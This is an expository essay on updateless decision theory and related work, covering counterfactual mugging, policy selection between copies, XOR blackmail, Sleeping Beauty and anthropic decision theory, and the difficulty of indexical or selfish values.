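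Counterfactual mugging is awkward for the usual defence of updating. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating in standard expected-utility theory, meaning that an agent that updates this way will keep to the plans it made beforehand. Economists often add a second principle, consequentialism, under which preferences after an observation should depend only on outcomes compatible with it. An agent can satisfy both principles in the urn case. In counterfactual mugging, the updating agent satisfies consequentialism but breaks its plan, while UDT1 keeps to the plan but violates consequentialism by giving weight to a prize it knows it will not get.

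### Does the world program contain the answer?

Anyone who writes Predict(S, "heads") into the world program seems to have already assumed that Omega's forecast varies with S. Drescher objects that the graphs in TDT assume the inference two-boxers dispute, and a similar objection therefore applies here.

The problem appears if we replace S inside the prediction routine with S₁, a fixed routine with the same code. Both versions describe the same physical events and give the same balance for whatever output S really returns. They differ only in what would happen if S returned something else. If S₁ stays fixed, paying loses $50 on average. The same change to Newcomb's problem makes two-boxing the better choice, and a causal decision theorist will say that the changed version is the correct one. If UDT1 can reach its verdicts only after a theorist has chosen between the two versions, the theorist's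 choice settles the dispute, and UDT1 only calculates the result.

The two world programs describe the same physical situation. One could answer that they still pose different problems, because the world program is part of the problem. But the purpose of a decision theory is to work out what would follow from an act the agent may not perform, so it cannot take that result as an input.

Dai has a better answer, which is that S in these examples stands for the agent's actual code and is not a variable. In the comments on AlephNeil's post, Nesov took UDT to need an explicit statement of where the agent's copies are. Dai replied that the agent was never supposed to get one. It knows its own source code through quining, a technique for writing programs that can reproduce their own text, and it has to work out what depends on its output. Dai admitted not knowing how to solve some problems with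 this part of the theory.

Nesov accepted the correction and developed the idea in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), which compares three ways of writing Newcomb's problem. In the first, the world program calls the agent's code twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. In the second, the prediction comes from another program, which always gives the same output as the agent but may look nothing like it. In the third, the predictor is also separate, but the world program receives the agent's action as a parameter. This makes it easy to consider only what the parameter affects and forget the prediction, although both matter equally.

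Nesov's remedy is to replace the parameter with the agent's code and discard the record of where that code was inserted. This turns the third version into the second, leaving a constant program, which has no parameters and whose text completely determines its output. The agent usually cannot calculate that output directly, but it can use any connection it finds to reason from "I return this action" to a conclusion about the output.

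On this approach the theorist can write either S or S₁, because a competent mathematical intuition will detect that the two have the same code. Identical code returns the same output on the same input, so an agent that supposes S pays must suppose that S₁ pays too.

The reply meets the objection that the problem statement has to contain the answer, but the disagreement is now about M. A causal decision theorist can still say that M should hold S₁ fixed when it evaluates an output that S does not return. For exact copies, that means supposing that the same code returns two different outputs, which is hard to defend. The position is easier to defend if the predictor relies on a rough psychological profile, since the profile can be wrong without contradiction. Dai's post gives no rule for how much else M should suppose is different in such cases.

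A theorist can also assume too much when turning a story into a program. AlephNeil considers a lesion that causes cancer and also inclines people to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. In UDT1 the agent chooses what S returns, so AlephNeil drops the supposed link between the lesion and the choice, and the agent smokes. One reader, who otherwise praised the post, thought this looked like cheating. The complaint has some force, because if the lesion does influence the decision, an accurate world program would give the agent different code or different inputs in the worlds where it has the lesion, and the theorist would have to specify which.

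Quining does not help people, who have to make decisions without being able to read their own source code. Dai suspected that it was a stopgap even for AI. Dai suggested instead that "what follows if I choose A" might mean what follows if everything with the same experiences and memories chooses A. A commenter objected that two agents could have the same experiences and memories but act differently because one contains a hidden piece of software.

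### The two problems Dai left open

The first open problem is logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, as if the agent had already worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. A UDT1 agent needs probabilities between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements it hasn't settled. For example, it may have to judge how likely Omega's prediction routine is to return "pay" without having time to run it. Dai assumes that M can somehow provide such judgements, whereas Slepnev's 2010 agent searches for proofs instead. Even the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty was provisional until somebody solved the problem. If Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent cannot work out, the result of the toss is logically uncertain too.

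The second problem is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Someone who wants fewer famines does not have a utility function over execution histories. A translation would have to specify which patterns in a run count as a famine, for every program that might be our universe, including programs with unfamiliar physics. If the translation is faithful, an output that is best by the preferences about programs is also best by the original preferences. Dai did not offer a method for producing such a translation.

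Dai wanted solutions general enough for what the physicist Max Tegmark calls the Level IV multiverse, where every mathematical structure is physically real. The agent's preferences would then cover all of mathematics, perhaps as a utility function over sentences of set theory. The agent would try to improve the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai proposed this as the default setting for a decision theory because nobody can rule out that all such structures exist.

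In a multiverse of that size, S receives the same input in a vast number of structures. In some of them, a random fluctuation has briefly assembled the agent with all its memories. Dai presumed that such worlds would have very low weights, by which he meant that the agent does not care much about them. On this reading, the weights are part of the agent's preferences, so translating those preferences includes choosing its prior.

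## Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai noticed that UDT1's formula did not match how Dai had been using it. In worked examples, Dai had described the agent as finding the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then applying it, but the formula only picks the best output for the input at hand. Dai had assumed that both methods would give the same output, because an agent that considers how its instances are logically connected would take the others into account. A puzzle about copies shows that the outputs may differ.

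### Two copies that must differ

Omega copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and offers each a choice between options A and B. The copies cannot talk to each other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Both run the same program S, and both want to maximize the total payout.

Copy 1 has to work out what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so whatever copy 1 concludes about A, it must also conclude about B with the letters swapped. If returning A means that copy 2 returns A as well, then returning B means that copy 2 also returns B, and both outputs are worth $0. If each letter instead means that copy 2 returns the other one, both outputs are worth $20. Either way the outputs tie, so copy 1 needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the first letter in the alphabet.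 Copy 2 reasons in the same way and uses the same rule, so both return A and get nothing.

It doesn't help to use probabilities. If M gives probability m that the copies will match, whichever letter copy 1 returns, then both outputs are worth 20 × (1 − m), which is a tie for every m. (If each copy could toss a coin, they would succeed half the time, but there are plans that always succeed.)

People find this easy because they can think of a rule like "the lower number takes the earlier letter". Some readers just solved the puzzle. Dai replied that they had missed the point, which was to find out whether an algorithm could reach the answer from logical correlations alone.

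### UDT1.1

Dai's fix, UDT1.1, is to put the input aside until the agent has chosen a mapping. In the notation of McAllister, a designer now also supplies a set of input-output mappings that the agent might implement. The mathematical intuition takes a mapping f in place of an input and an output, so M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented f. The agent computes

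EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every mapping, again summing over all E. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). For the two copies there are four mappings:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total payout |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

A tie remains, but it is harmless. Neither copy has used its number yet, so both do the same calculation, and the same tie-breaking rule gives them the same mapping. If they get the mapping in the third row, copy 1 looks up its number and returns A, and copy 2 returns B.

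The change also simplifies M's task. UDT1 depends on what one output implies about another, and the problem gives no good way to determine this. Under UDT1.1, f already specifies both outputs, so M only has to work out what the world program does with them.

The calculation does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat it. However, the number of mappings to search soon becomes enormous. One reader objected that a copy that has already seen a 1 can only choose the output on 1. Another replied that the agent may have received the number without processing it, as if the number were stored unread in external memory. They agreed that the input must be clearly defined. Anything the agent has already processed when it chooses f counts as part of its program and may affect its probabilities or utilities.

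### Was UDT1 really at fault?

McAllister argued in a discussion with Nesov and Dai that UDT1 can solve the puzzle if it has a suitable mathematical intuition. In McAllister's example, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B, whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 then expects $20 from returning A and nothing from returning B, while copy 2 expects $20 from B and nothing from A. So copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, as each expected of the other, and they collect the money.

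Nesov called this cheating because the formula leaves M open. By picking a suitable M, a designer can make UDT1 take any available action, even the worst, in any problem, so an example in which it gets the right answer proves very little. In Nesov's view, M stands for a general method of estimating what follows from what, and the designer is not free to choose its results for a particular problem.

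McAllister answered by looking for conditions on M that do not mention the right answer. The intuition should be certain about what follows from each output. It should be accurate, so that the agent gets the utility it expects. It should also be accurate about what would happen if someone forced one copy to return the other letter and changed nothing else. McAllister checked the possible intuitions case by case and found that only two meet all these conditions, and that the agent wins with either. In one, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, and in the other they swap.

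Nesov objected that something still has to decide between the two intuitions, and that an agent that cannot infer which is correct should not be certain of either. McAllister thought an arbitrary tie-breaking rule would be enough here, as in UDT1.1, but was not optimistic about other games.

Nesov also thought that Dai was wrong to assume symmetry, because the inputs "1" and "2" are different and a real method for estimating logical consequences might treat them differently. Dai asked what in UDT1 would make it do so. That question can't be answered without specifying M, so the puzzle does not prove that UDT1 must fail. But it shows that UDT1 depends entirely on M for coordination, whereas UDT1.1 builds coordination into the formula.

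### The agent's selves as players in a game

LessWrong gives another example, in which UDT1 can fail even though the good plans are not tied. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and asks whether it wants $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way. The agent gets the amount it names only if the simulated agent names the same amount.

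| | Twin says $10 | Twin says $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Agent says $20 | $0 | $20 |

Suppose M assigns probability r to the twin asking for $20, whatever the agent asks for. Asking for $20 is then worth 20r and asking for $10 is worth 10 × (1 − r), so a UDT1 agent asks for $20 only if r is above 1/3. If the agent thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to ask for $10 after the other result, it asks for $10 after this one too, and its pessimistic prediction turns out to be correct. UDT1.1 compares the four mappings from results to requests and always asks for $20.

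This case also shows that McAllister's conditions do not guarantee a good result. An agent that is certain its twin will say $10 correctly predicts what it will get, and also that it would get nothing if someone forced it to say $20. Its intuition meets all the conditions, but the agent gets only half of the money available.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. We can treat the agent in each situation it might face as a separate player. Because none of these players updates, they all care about the same prior-weighted average and so have the same utility function. If they did update, each would care only about its own branch, and their interests could conflict. Both players saying $10 is an equilibrium, and both saying $20 is a better one. A player who takes the others' choices as given can't move from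 the worse equilibrium to the better one, but an agent that picks a policy chooses for all the players at once, so it can pick the better one.

When all players have the same utility function, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium. If one player could raise the shared utility by changing its own action, the original policy would not have been the best. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a post from February 2018, Slepnev uses this fact to argue that an agent using UDT in such a game does not need to assume that the other players use it too, because it can simply play its part in the best joint policy.

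Slepnev liked this idea because people could use it in real life, whereas the usual version of UDT requires detailed proofs about other people's minds. But a commenter pointed out that it may be a mistake for one player to follow the best plan alone if the others have already settled on a worse one. Slepnev agreed that it would be more accurate to say a player is "justified in assuming" that the others follow UDT, and remained unsure about the whole idea.

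Another commenter thought UDT1.1 was a way to select the best equilibrium. Slepnev disagreed and offered two games to show that UDT1.1 has a different purpose. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

- **Matching:** if both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing.
- **Obeying:** the experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither does, they get nothing.

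Slepnev holds that UDT1 can solve Matching, even though the game has both a good and a bad equilibrium. Because Alice and Bob have received the same input, UDT1 can prove that each wins $200 if every instance with this input presses button 2. UDT1 gets stuck on Obeying, although that game has only one equilibrium. An agent told to press button 1 would like to prove that the prize is $500 if everyone with that instruction obeys. It can't, because the other player may have received the other instruction, which the statement does not cover. UDT1.1 can consider the mapping "press whichever button I am told to", which covers both instructions. Slepnev concludes that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but does not choose between them.

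The commenter replied that UDT1 should have no trouble obeying unless it thinks that its own obedience makes the other player's less likely. Even then, obeying is never worse. Let q be the probability that the other player obeys if the agent does, and q′ the probability that they obey if the agent does not. Obeying is worth 100 + 400q and disobeying is worth 100q′, so the two tie only if q is 0 and q′ is 1. As Slepnev made clear in reply, his agent fails because it relies on proofs. With a probabilistic mathematical intuition, the difference becomes fuzzier. For Dai's original kind of agent, the coin example suggests that equilibrium selection is a large part of what UDT1.1 adds.

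Choosing a policy works this well only because the players agree about what they want. Dai asked about a harder game in which two agents with the same program but different preferences must again choose different options, which gives one of them 5 and the other 4. These agents have no shared utility for a policy to maximise. If logical correlation could not coordinate two copies with identical aims, Dai saw little hope that it would produce a fair result here. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats this as an open problem for separate UDT agents, which need some way to predict and trust each other.

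### Taylor's result

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves the result stated in its title, which generalizes the claim that the best policy is an equilibrium. A Cartesian environment has a clear boundary between the agent and the world. The world moves from state to state, each state gives the agent an observation, and the agent's action affects which state comes next. The process ends in a state that has a utility. "Memoryless" means that the agent acts on its current observation alone. Taylor also assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

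Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver all fit this description if Omega makes its predictions by running a copy of the agent, because the copy's decision is then another state in which the agent acts.

Take a policy π. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that the agent passes through state s under π, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a there once and following π afterwards. Taylor calls π locally optimal if every action it might take after an observation maximises

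Σ N(s) × Q(s, a)

where the sum is over the states that produce this observation. The weights N(s) come from the self-indication assumption (SIA), which makes an agent more likely to be in a situation the more often that situation occurs. Changing one action and holding the rest of the policy fixed is the CDT part. The driver of the earlier puzzle, who gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and holds behaviour at the other exit fixed, was applying exactly this test.

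The proof looks at a small change to the policy. Suppose the agent shifts a small probability ε from action a to action b after some observation. To a first approximation, its expected utility at the start changes by

ε × Σ N(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

If π fails the local test, then this is positive for some observation and pair of actions, so the agent could have started with a better policy. An optimal policy must therefore pass.

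A policy can pass this test without being the best one. If the absent-minded driver gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 2 for driving past both, always driving on gets 2. But a driver whose policy is always to turn off can be sure of being at the first exit. Driving on just this once would lead to the second exit, where the driver would turn off and get 0. Always turning off therefore passes the test, though it gets only 1. UDT1 avoids this mistake because the driver receives the same input at both exits, so it considers one output for both. It has trouble only when it must coordinate its outputs on different inputs.

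Taylor's result makes UDT look less exotic, since a causal decision theorist who uses SIA could follow the best policy without wanting to depart from it. How much this matters depends on the assumption about copies, because a predictor that proves a theorem about the agent, or relies on a psychological profile, never puts the agent in a state where it might be the simulated one. Taylor leaves open what happens without the clean boundary, for instance when the agent simulates its predictor.

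### Parfit's hitchhiker

When only one input matters, choosing a policy is simple, and UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree. Parfit's hitchhiker, the earlier case of the traveller stranded in the desert, is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the usual version, the driver asks for $1,000 on arrival and cannot enforce payment, but is very good at telling whether a promise is sincere. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that this driver, unlike Omega, has understandable reasons for making a prediction, because the driver wants to be paid without going to court.

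Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), set the driver's accuracy at 99% and the cost of being left to die at the equivalent of $1,000,000. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy on reaching town | Chance of a lift | Result with a lift | Result without | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
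| Refuse | 1% | $0 | −$1,000,000 | −$990,000 |

A UDT agent pays the driver once in town. CDT and EDT agents would refuse, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them in the desert. Paying is the better policy even if the driver's accuracy is far below 99%, as long as it is slightly better than a coin toss.

Adding $1,001,000 to every result turns the table into a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Omega fills the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Many people who would pay the driver would still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, because one story emphasizes a death in the desert and the other emphasizes money left on the table. They also mention that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. That difference seems more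 important to me, and it is a reason to be careful about using the hitchhiker as evidence for UDT, because people may want to pay out of gratitude or honesty.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which the agent chooses as though it set the output of its decision function. In their equations, the agent picks one action at a time, and Slepnev complained that the theory had mysteriously gone back to UDT1. But in a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory*, they say they prefer a version that searches over policies. The difference matters in some dilemmas with several agents, but not in the ones they discuss.

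### XOR blackmail

UDT recommends paying in the hitchhiker case but not in XOR blackmail, so it is not a rule to pay whenever a predictor is involved. In XOR blackmail ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or"), a homeowner has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost $10,000. Omega knows whether there are termites and can predict what the homeowner will do. It sends a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The letter explains all this.

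| Policy on getting the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, −$100 | No letter, −$10,000 | −$199 |
| Refuse | No letter, $0 | Letter comes, −$10,000 | −$100 |

An agent using UDT refuses to pay. The policy affects when the letter comes, but the chance of termites is 1% in both rows, so the expected cost of an infestation is the same for both policies. A payer therefore loses an extra $99 on average.

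An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons differently. It concludes that if it pays, the house must have no termites and it loses $100, whereas if it refuses, the house must have termites and it loses $10,000, so it pays. Paying gives it evidence that the house has no termites but doesn't affect whether it does. The agent receives the letter 99% of the time because it is the sort of agent that pays. An agent that refuses seldom gets the letter, but when it does, it can be certain that its house has termites.

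Soares and Fallenstein describe the same structure with larger sums. An automated investor assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the investor sends it a similar message demanding $100 million. On average, payers lose $100.2 million and refusers lose $0.6 million. They offer this as a case that Eells's defence of EDT does not cover. The terms of the message create the connection between paying and good news, so the agent cannot remove it by noticing its own inclinations.

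CDT also refuses in these cases, since paying does not remove the termites or the scandal. But CDT is vulnerable to a different threat, which Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher has built a virus that, once released, will crash the market, costing both sides at least $150 million, unless the investor pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only when sure that the investor will pay. Once the virus is out, paying prevents the crash, so a CDT agent pays, and the researcher, who can predict this, releases it. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the threat and loses nothing.

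That policy depends on what the agent believes about blackmailers before any threat arrives. If some researchers release the virus without checking, an agent that refuses will sometimes suffer the crash. Suppose payers always face the threat and a crash costs exactly $150 million. Refusing is then better as long as refusers face the threat less than two-thirds of the time.

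## Copies, anthropic probability and selfish values

In Dai's 1997 cloning puzzle, someone wakes up and has to judge how likely they are to be the clone. A UDT agent, like Dai's 2001 oracle, doesn't need this probability, because the original and the clone run the same program on the same input and so do the same thing.

In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), which he posted under the name cousin_it, Slepnev admits that this is counterintuitive. There is obviously a fact about what day it is when someone wakes up, but he advises acting as if there weren't until you learn the answer: "You're all your copies at once." Another reader explained that if "you" are the abstract algorithm, there is only one of you, and you can be uncertain only about what the algorithm's output will affect.

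### Sleeping Beauty as a bet

Philosophers call reasoning from one's own existence or position "anthropic", and Sleeping Beauty is their standard test case. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, takes a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wakes again on Tuesday. Nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

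Halfers say 1/2, because Beauty always knew she would wake up and so has learned nothing. They split the other half equally between the two tails awakenings, following the self-sampling assumption. Thirders use the self-indication assumption (SIA) and give 1/3 to each of the three possible awakenings. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, a thirder's probability of heads rises to 1/2 and a halfer's rises to 2/3, which is odd for a fair coin. Most people would like to say 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but that is inconsistent with ordinary updating.

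Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets this dispute aside and asks what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so she buys either every time or never. If she adds up the winnings from all her awakenings, the expected value of buying is

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

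and she should buy at any price below 2/3. But she might think of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people, since neither remembers the other, and care about how well off they are on average. Then buying is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

and she should buy only below 1/2. She bets like a thirder in the first case and like a halfer in the second, although the coin has a probability of 1/2 in both calculations. The dispute is now about what she values, and in particular whether a gain for each of two people counts double.

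In the averaging version, Beauty's top price depends on how many people she cares about who have nothing to do with the experiment. If she includes ten such people in the average, her price rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number of bystanders grows. Armstrong points out that halfers have a similar problem, because their answers move closer to those of the thirders as they include more observers in the reference class.

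For an agent that updates, choosing a probability is not enough to determine a price. The agent must also decide whether to take account of the purchase it would make on the other tails day. If Beauty adds up her winnings, the most she would pay is as follows:

| Probability of heads on waking | Counts only this purchase (CDT) | Counts both tails purchases (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50p | 67p |
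| 1/3 | 67p | 80p |

The two entries of 67p mean that nobody can tell from Beauty's bets alone whether she is a halfer or a thirder. The 80p is a mistake by the standards she had on Sunday, because it would lead her to buy a coupon at 75p each time she wakes, which loses her 12.5p on average. She has counted the extra awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the number of purchases.

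She can even lose money for certain. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) describes a pair of bets taken from Briggs (2010). To use simple numbers, suppose Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. On each awakening, she is offered another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. An EDT thirder finds both attractive, but if she accepts them she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (2 × $6 − $14).

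### Twenty rooms

Yudkowsky devised a case in which updating has a similar effect on a whole group. Twenty copies of an agent wake up in separate rooms. The coin is a binary digit of pi unknown to the agent. On heads, 18 rooms are green and 2 are red, and on tails the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one, and does so only if they all agree. The agent cares equally about all its copies.

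| | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 × $1 | 2 × −$3 | $12 |
| Tails | 2 × $1 | 18 × −$3 | −$52 |

Before any copy wakes, the expected value of agreeing is 1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 52 = −$20. But a copy that wakes in a green room and updates will think heads is 90% likely, so it values agreeing at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60. All the copies in green rooms therefore agree to a deal they would have paid beforehand to avoid. A UDT agent compares the policy of agreeing in green rooms, worth −$20, with the policy of refusing, worth $0, and refuses.

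The result doesn't depend on selfishness or on special feelings about copies. In another version, Yudkowsky has an agent that only wants paperclips. Agreeing creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, so its expected value is −1 paperclip before updating and +0.6 after.

It doesn't depend on copying either. A reader called Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with twenty ordinary people who each draw a marble from a bucket, which contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. Someone who draws a green marble really should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. The 90% goes wrong only because of how the group makes its decision. If the experimenter instead picked one person at random and asked them only if their marble was green, agreeing would be worth

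1/2 × 18/20 × 12 − 1/2 × 2/20 × 52 = $2.80

in advance, and the plan and the updated calculation would both favour it. In the original case there is always someone with a green marble to ask, so the group faces the bad deal just as often as the good one.

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take only its share of the responsibility, which is 1/18 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Agreeing is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2, so an updating agent refuses. Yudkowsky initially disliked the rule. It works here, but only because dividing by the number of people in green rooms cancels the update and gives heads and tails equal weight again.

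*The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* argues instead that a participant should keep the 90% and base all personal decisions on it, because the plan made beforehand is an agreement among everyone, not any one person's decision. This explains why the two calculations differ, but the plan is still just as profitable, and someone holding a green marble still has to say yes or no.

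Yudkowsky took the case to show that agents would modify themselves to stop updating on anthropic evidence, but he was uneasy about this. Without such evidence, he thought, an agent might have to conclude that it is a Boltzmann brain, a randomly assembled mind. Dai replied that an AI running UDT would not conclude either way, since it is always both. It would just notice that most of the good it can do by deciding well is around its ordinary instances.

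### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong develops this approach into anthropic decision theory, which Armstrong describes as the anthropic version of UDT. It uses only what halfers and thirders agree on, such as the coin's ordinary probability, Beauty's utility function and the fact that identical copies decide alike. Three principles do the work that anthropic probabilities would otherwise do:

- An agent can commit its future selves to a decision, as long as they remember the commitment and share its preferences.
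- It doesn't matter how a situation came about if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same.
- If two situations have the same possible joint decisions, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both.

The first principle settles the ordinary Sleeping Beauty case, because Beauty can choose a rule on Sunday. The second extends the answer to a variant where nobody exists on Sunday and a machine creates one or two people after the toss. A causal decision theorist could object to the third, because it leaves out combinations in which the copies choose differently and so assumes that their choices are linked. Armstrong needs this principle only for selfish agents.

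Selfish agents are hard to define. After heads, the machine creates either Beauty or Snow White, each with an overall probability of 1/4, and after tails it creates both. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses nothing when Snow White alone exists and buys a losing coupon. Buying at price x is then worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2 to Beauty, so she buys at prices below 2/3. But Snow White is psychologically identical to her, so Beauty might instead count whoever exists after heads as herself. In that case buying is worth −x/2 + (1 − x)/2, and she buys only at prices below 1/2.

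To cover agents that aren't identical, Armstrong introduces linkings, which are restrictions on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. For two copies, "We will decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "We will decide in opposite ways" is not, because copies that believe it will still reason alike. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the ordinary probabilities.

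For example, suppose each Beauty has a separate 50% chance of valuing the coupon at an extra 5p because she likes its colour. They can still rely on making the same choice if the price is below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices, a Beauty who believed they would match might buy when the other did not, so the belief would not be self-confirming.

Armstrong doesn't claim that this is the ideal decision theory. When agents differ, they may disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, and the theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide those gains. When the number of observers is infinite, both ways of assigning anthropic probabilities break down, but the theory still works if utilities are bounded.

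### Probability or ethics?

Bostrom used a story about a presumptuous philosopher to argue against SIA. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories left, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true.

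Dai translated the story into UDT. Both theories keep a weight of 1/2, but the agent's code runs about a trillion times as often if the larger universe is real, so its decision has about a trillion times the consequences there. Suppose skipping the experiment saves a dollar each time, but if the universe is small, a power plant built on the wrong theory explodes and kills someone. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare must weigh a trillion people saving a dollar each against one death. If the savings outweigh the death, the agent skips the experiment, just as the presumptuous philosopher would.

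Dai concluded that UDT turns problems about anthropic reasoning into ethical problems, and saw three ways to respond. People with strong intuitions about probability could adjust their ethics to match, and people with strong ethical intuitions could adjust their views on probability. Others could reject the approach because they think beliefs and ethics should not be so closely connected. Dai went back and forth between the first two responses.

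One LessWrong commenter thought UDT mostly avoided the problem of anthropic reasoning, and found this ironic because Dai had invented it to understand that problem. The commenter argued that someone who goes through many copying experiments will see certain results more often than others, and that there ought to be a fact about which frequencies to expect. Dai answered that an outside observer can already say which copies will remember which frequencies, and asked what else there was to find out.

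Dai also argued that observed frequencies may be a poor guide to action. Each round of his example begins with a person labelled A. The experimenter makes two copies, B and C, and asks all three to guess whether they are A. A correct guess earns a cake. Only A survives to the next round. The survivor therefore remembers having been A every time, yet guessing "not A" gets cake for twice as many people. The commenter called it cheating to change the frequencies by killing observers. If everyone who learns their label counts, only a third of them are A. That seems a fair reply, but it requires deciding whom to count, which was the original problem.

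DiGiovanni takes the third of Dai's options, arguing that the probability of tails should not depend on whether Beauty is altruistic or which decision theory she accepts, and calls it "bizarrely ad hoc" to adjust beliefs for such reasons. On this view, the certain loss of $2 is a reason for Beauty to commit herself on Sunday if she can, but has no bearing on what she should believe when she wakes up. This is a reasonable objection to using betting results to prove that halfers or thirders are right. It is a weaker objection to UDT, which can leave Beauty's beliefs alone because they don't affect what she does.

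Dai has since become less confident, and in a 2023 list of unsolved problems asked where the preferences that replace anthropic probabilities are supposed to come from. Dai knew of no good reason to think the approach was wrong, but noted that people don't have a great record of solving ethical problems.

### Caring about "me"

People care about themselves more than about others, and this preference is hard to fit into UDT because "me" refers to a different person for each copy. Values that contain a word such as "me" or "now" are called indexical. Armstrong compares two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong". If they live in different countries, the same belief gives them opposite aims.

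Indexical values are unstable under copying. In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist could turn out to be either copy, so it wants the chooser to give the other copy two units. Afterwards, the chooser is still an egoist and takes the one unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before it is copied.

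UDT avoids the conflict because its utility function U applies to complete histories of the world programs, which have no marker for "me". Two copies with the same code have the same U, so they rank every history the same way. The agent can still favour one copy, such as the one in room 1, but then the copy in room 2 will also favour the copy in room 1.

Dai doesn't regard this as a solution, because it assumes that the agent has no indexical values, and humans seem to have them. Dai's post describes three designs for a selfish agent. Like AIXI, the first cares only about its own perceptions. The second has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. The third starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. The first and third refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want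 to modify themselves. The second is stable, but humans aren't born with such a description of themselves in their brains.

A commenter replied that people don't need a description, because a brain can point to the person it is in, much as a file offset finds the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. Human selfishness may well work this way. But copying a person is like moving the offset to another computer, where it may no longer find the right data.

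An AI of the third kind would freeze its values as they are and become an agent of the second kind. Dai thinks that people could instead decide that it was a mistake to let their values change with each observation, and rewind them. Someone who rewound their values to before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai did not know which option was right, and said much the same thirteen years later in comments on DiGiovanni's post. If agents generally have reason to drop indexical values, then most agents that ever exist will descend from ones that did so, and Dai found it strange that the correct values might be ones that almost nobody has. DiGiovanni saw no mystery in this, because predecessors had bound those agents but not DiGiovanni.

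Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents, thinks the problem is less serious and compares copies that disagree to a person whose preferences shift as a reward gets close. Human psychology may work this way in both cases, but Kosoy considers it irrational not to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. In Kosoy's view, rational agents should be able to settle such conflicts by internal negotiation and end up with a single consistent set of values.

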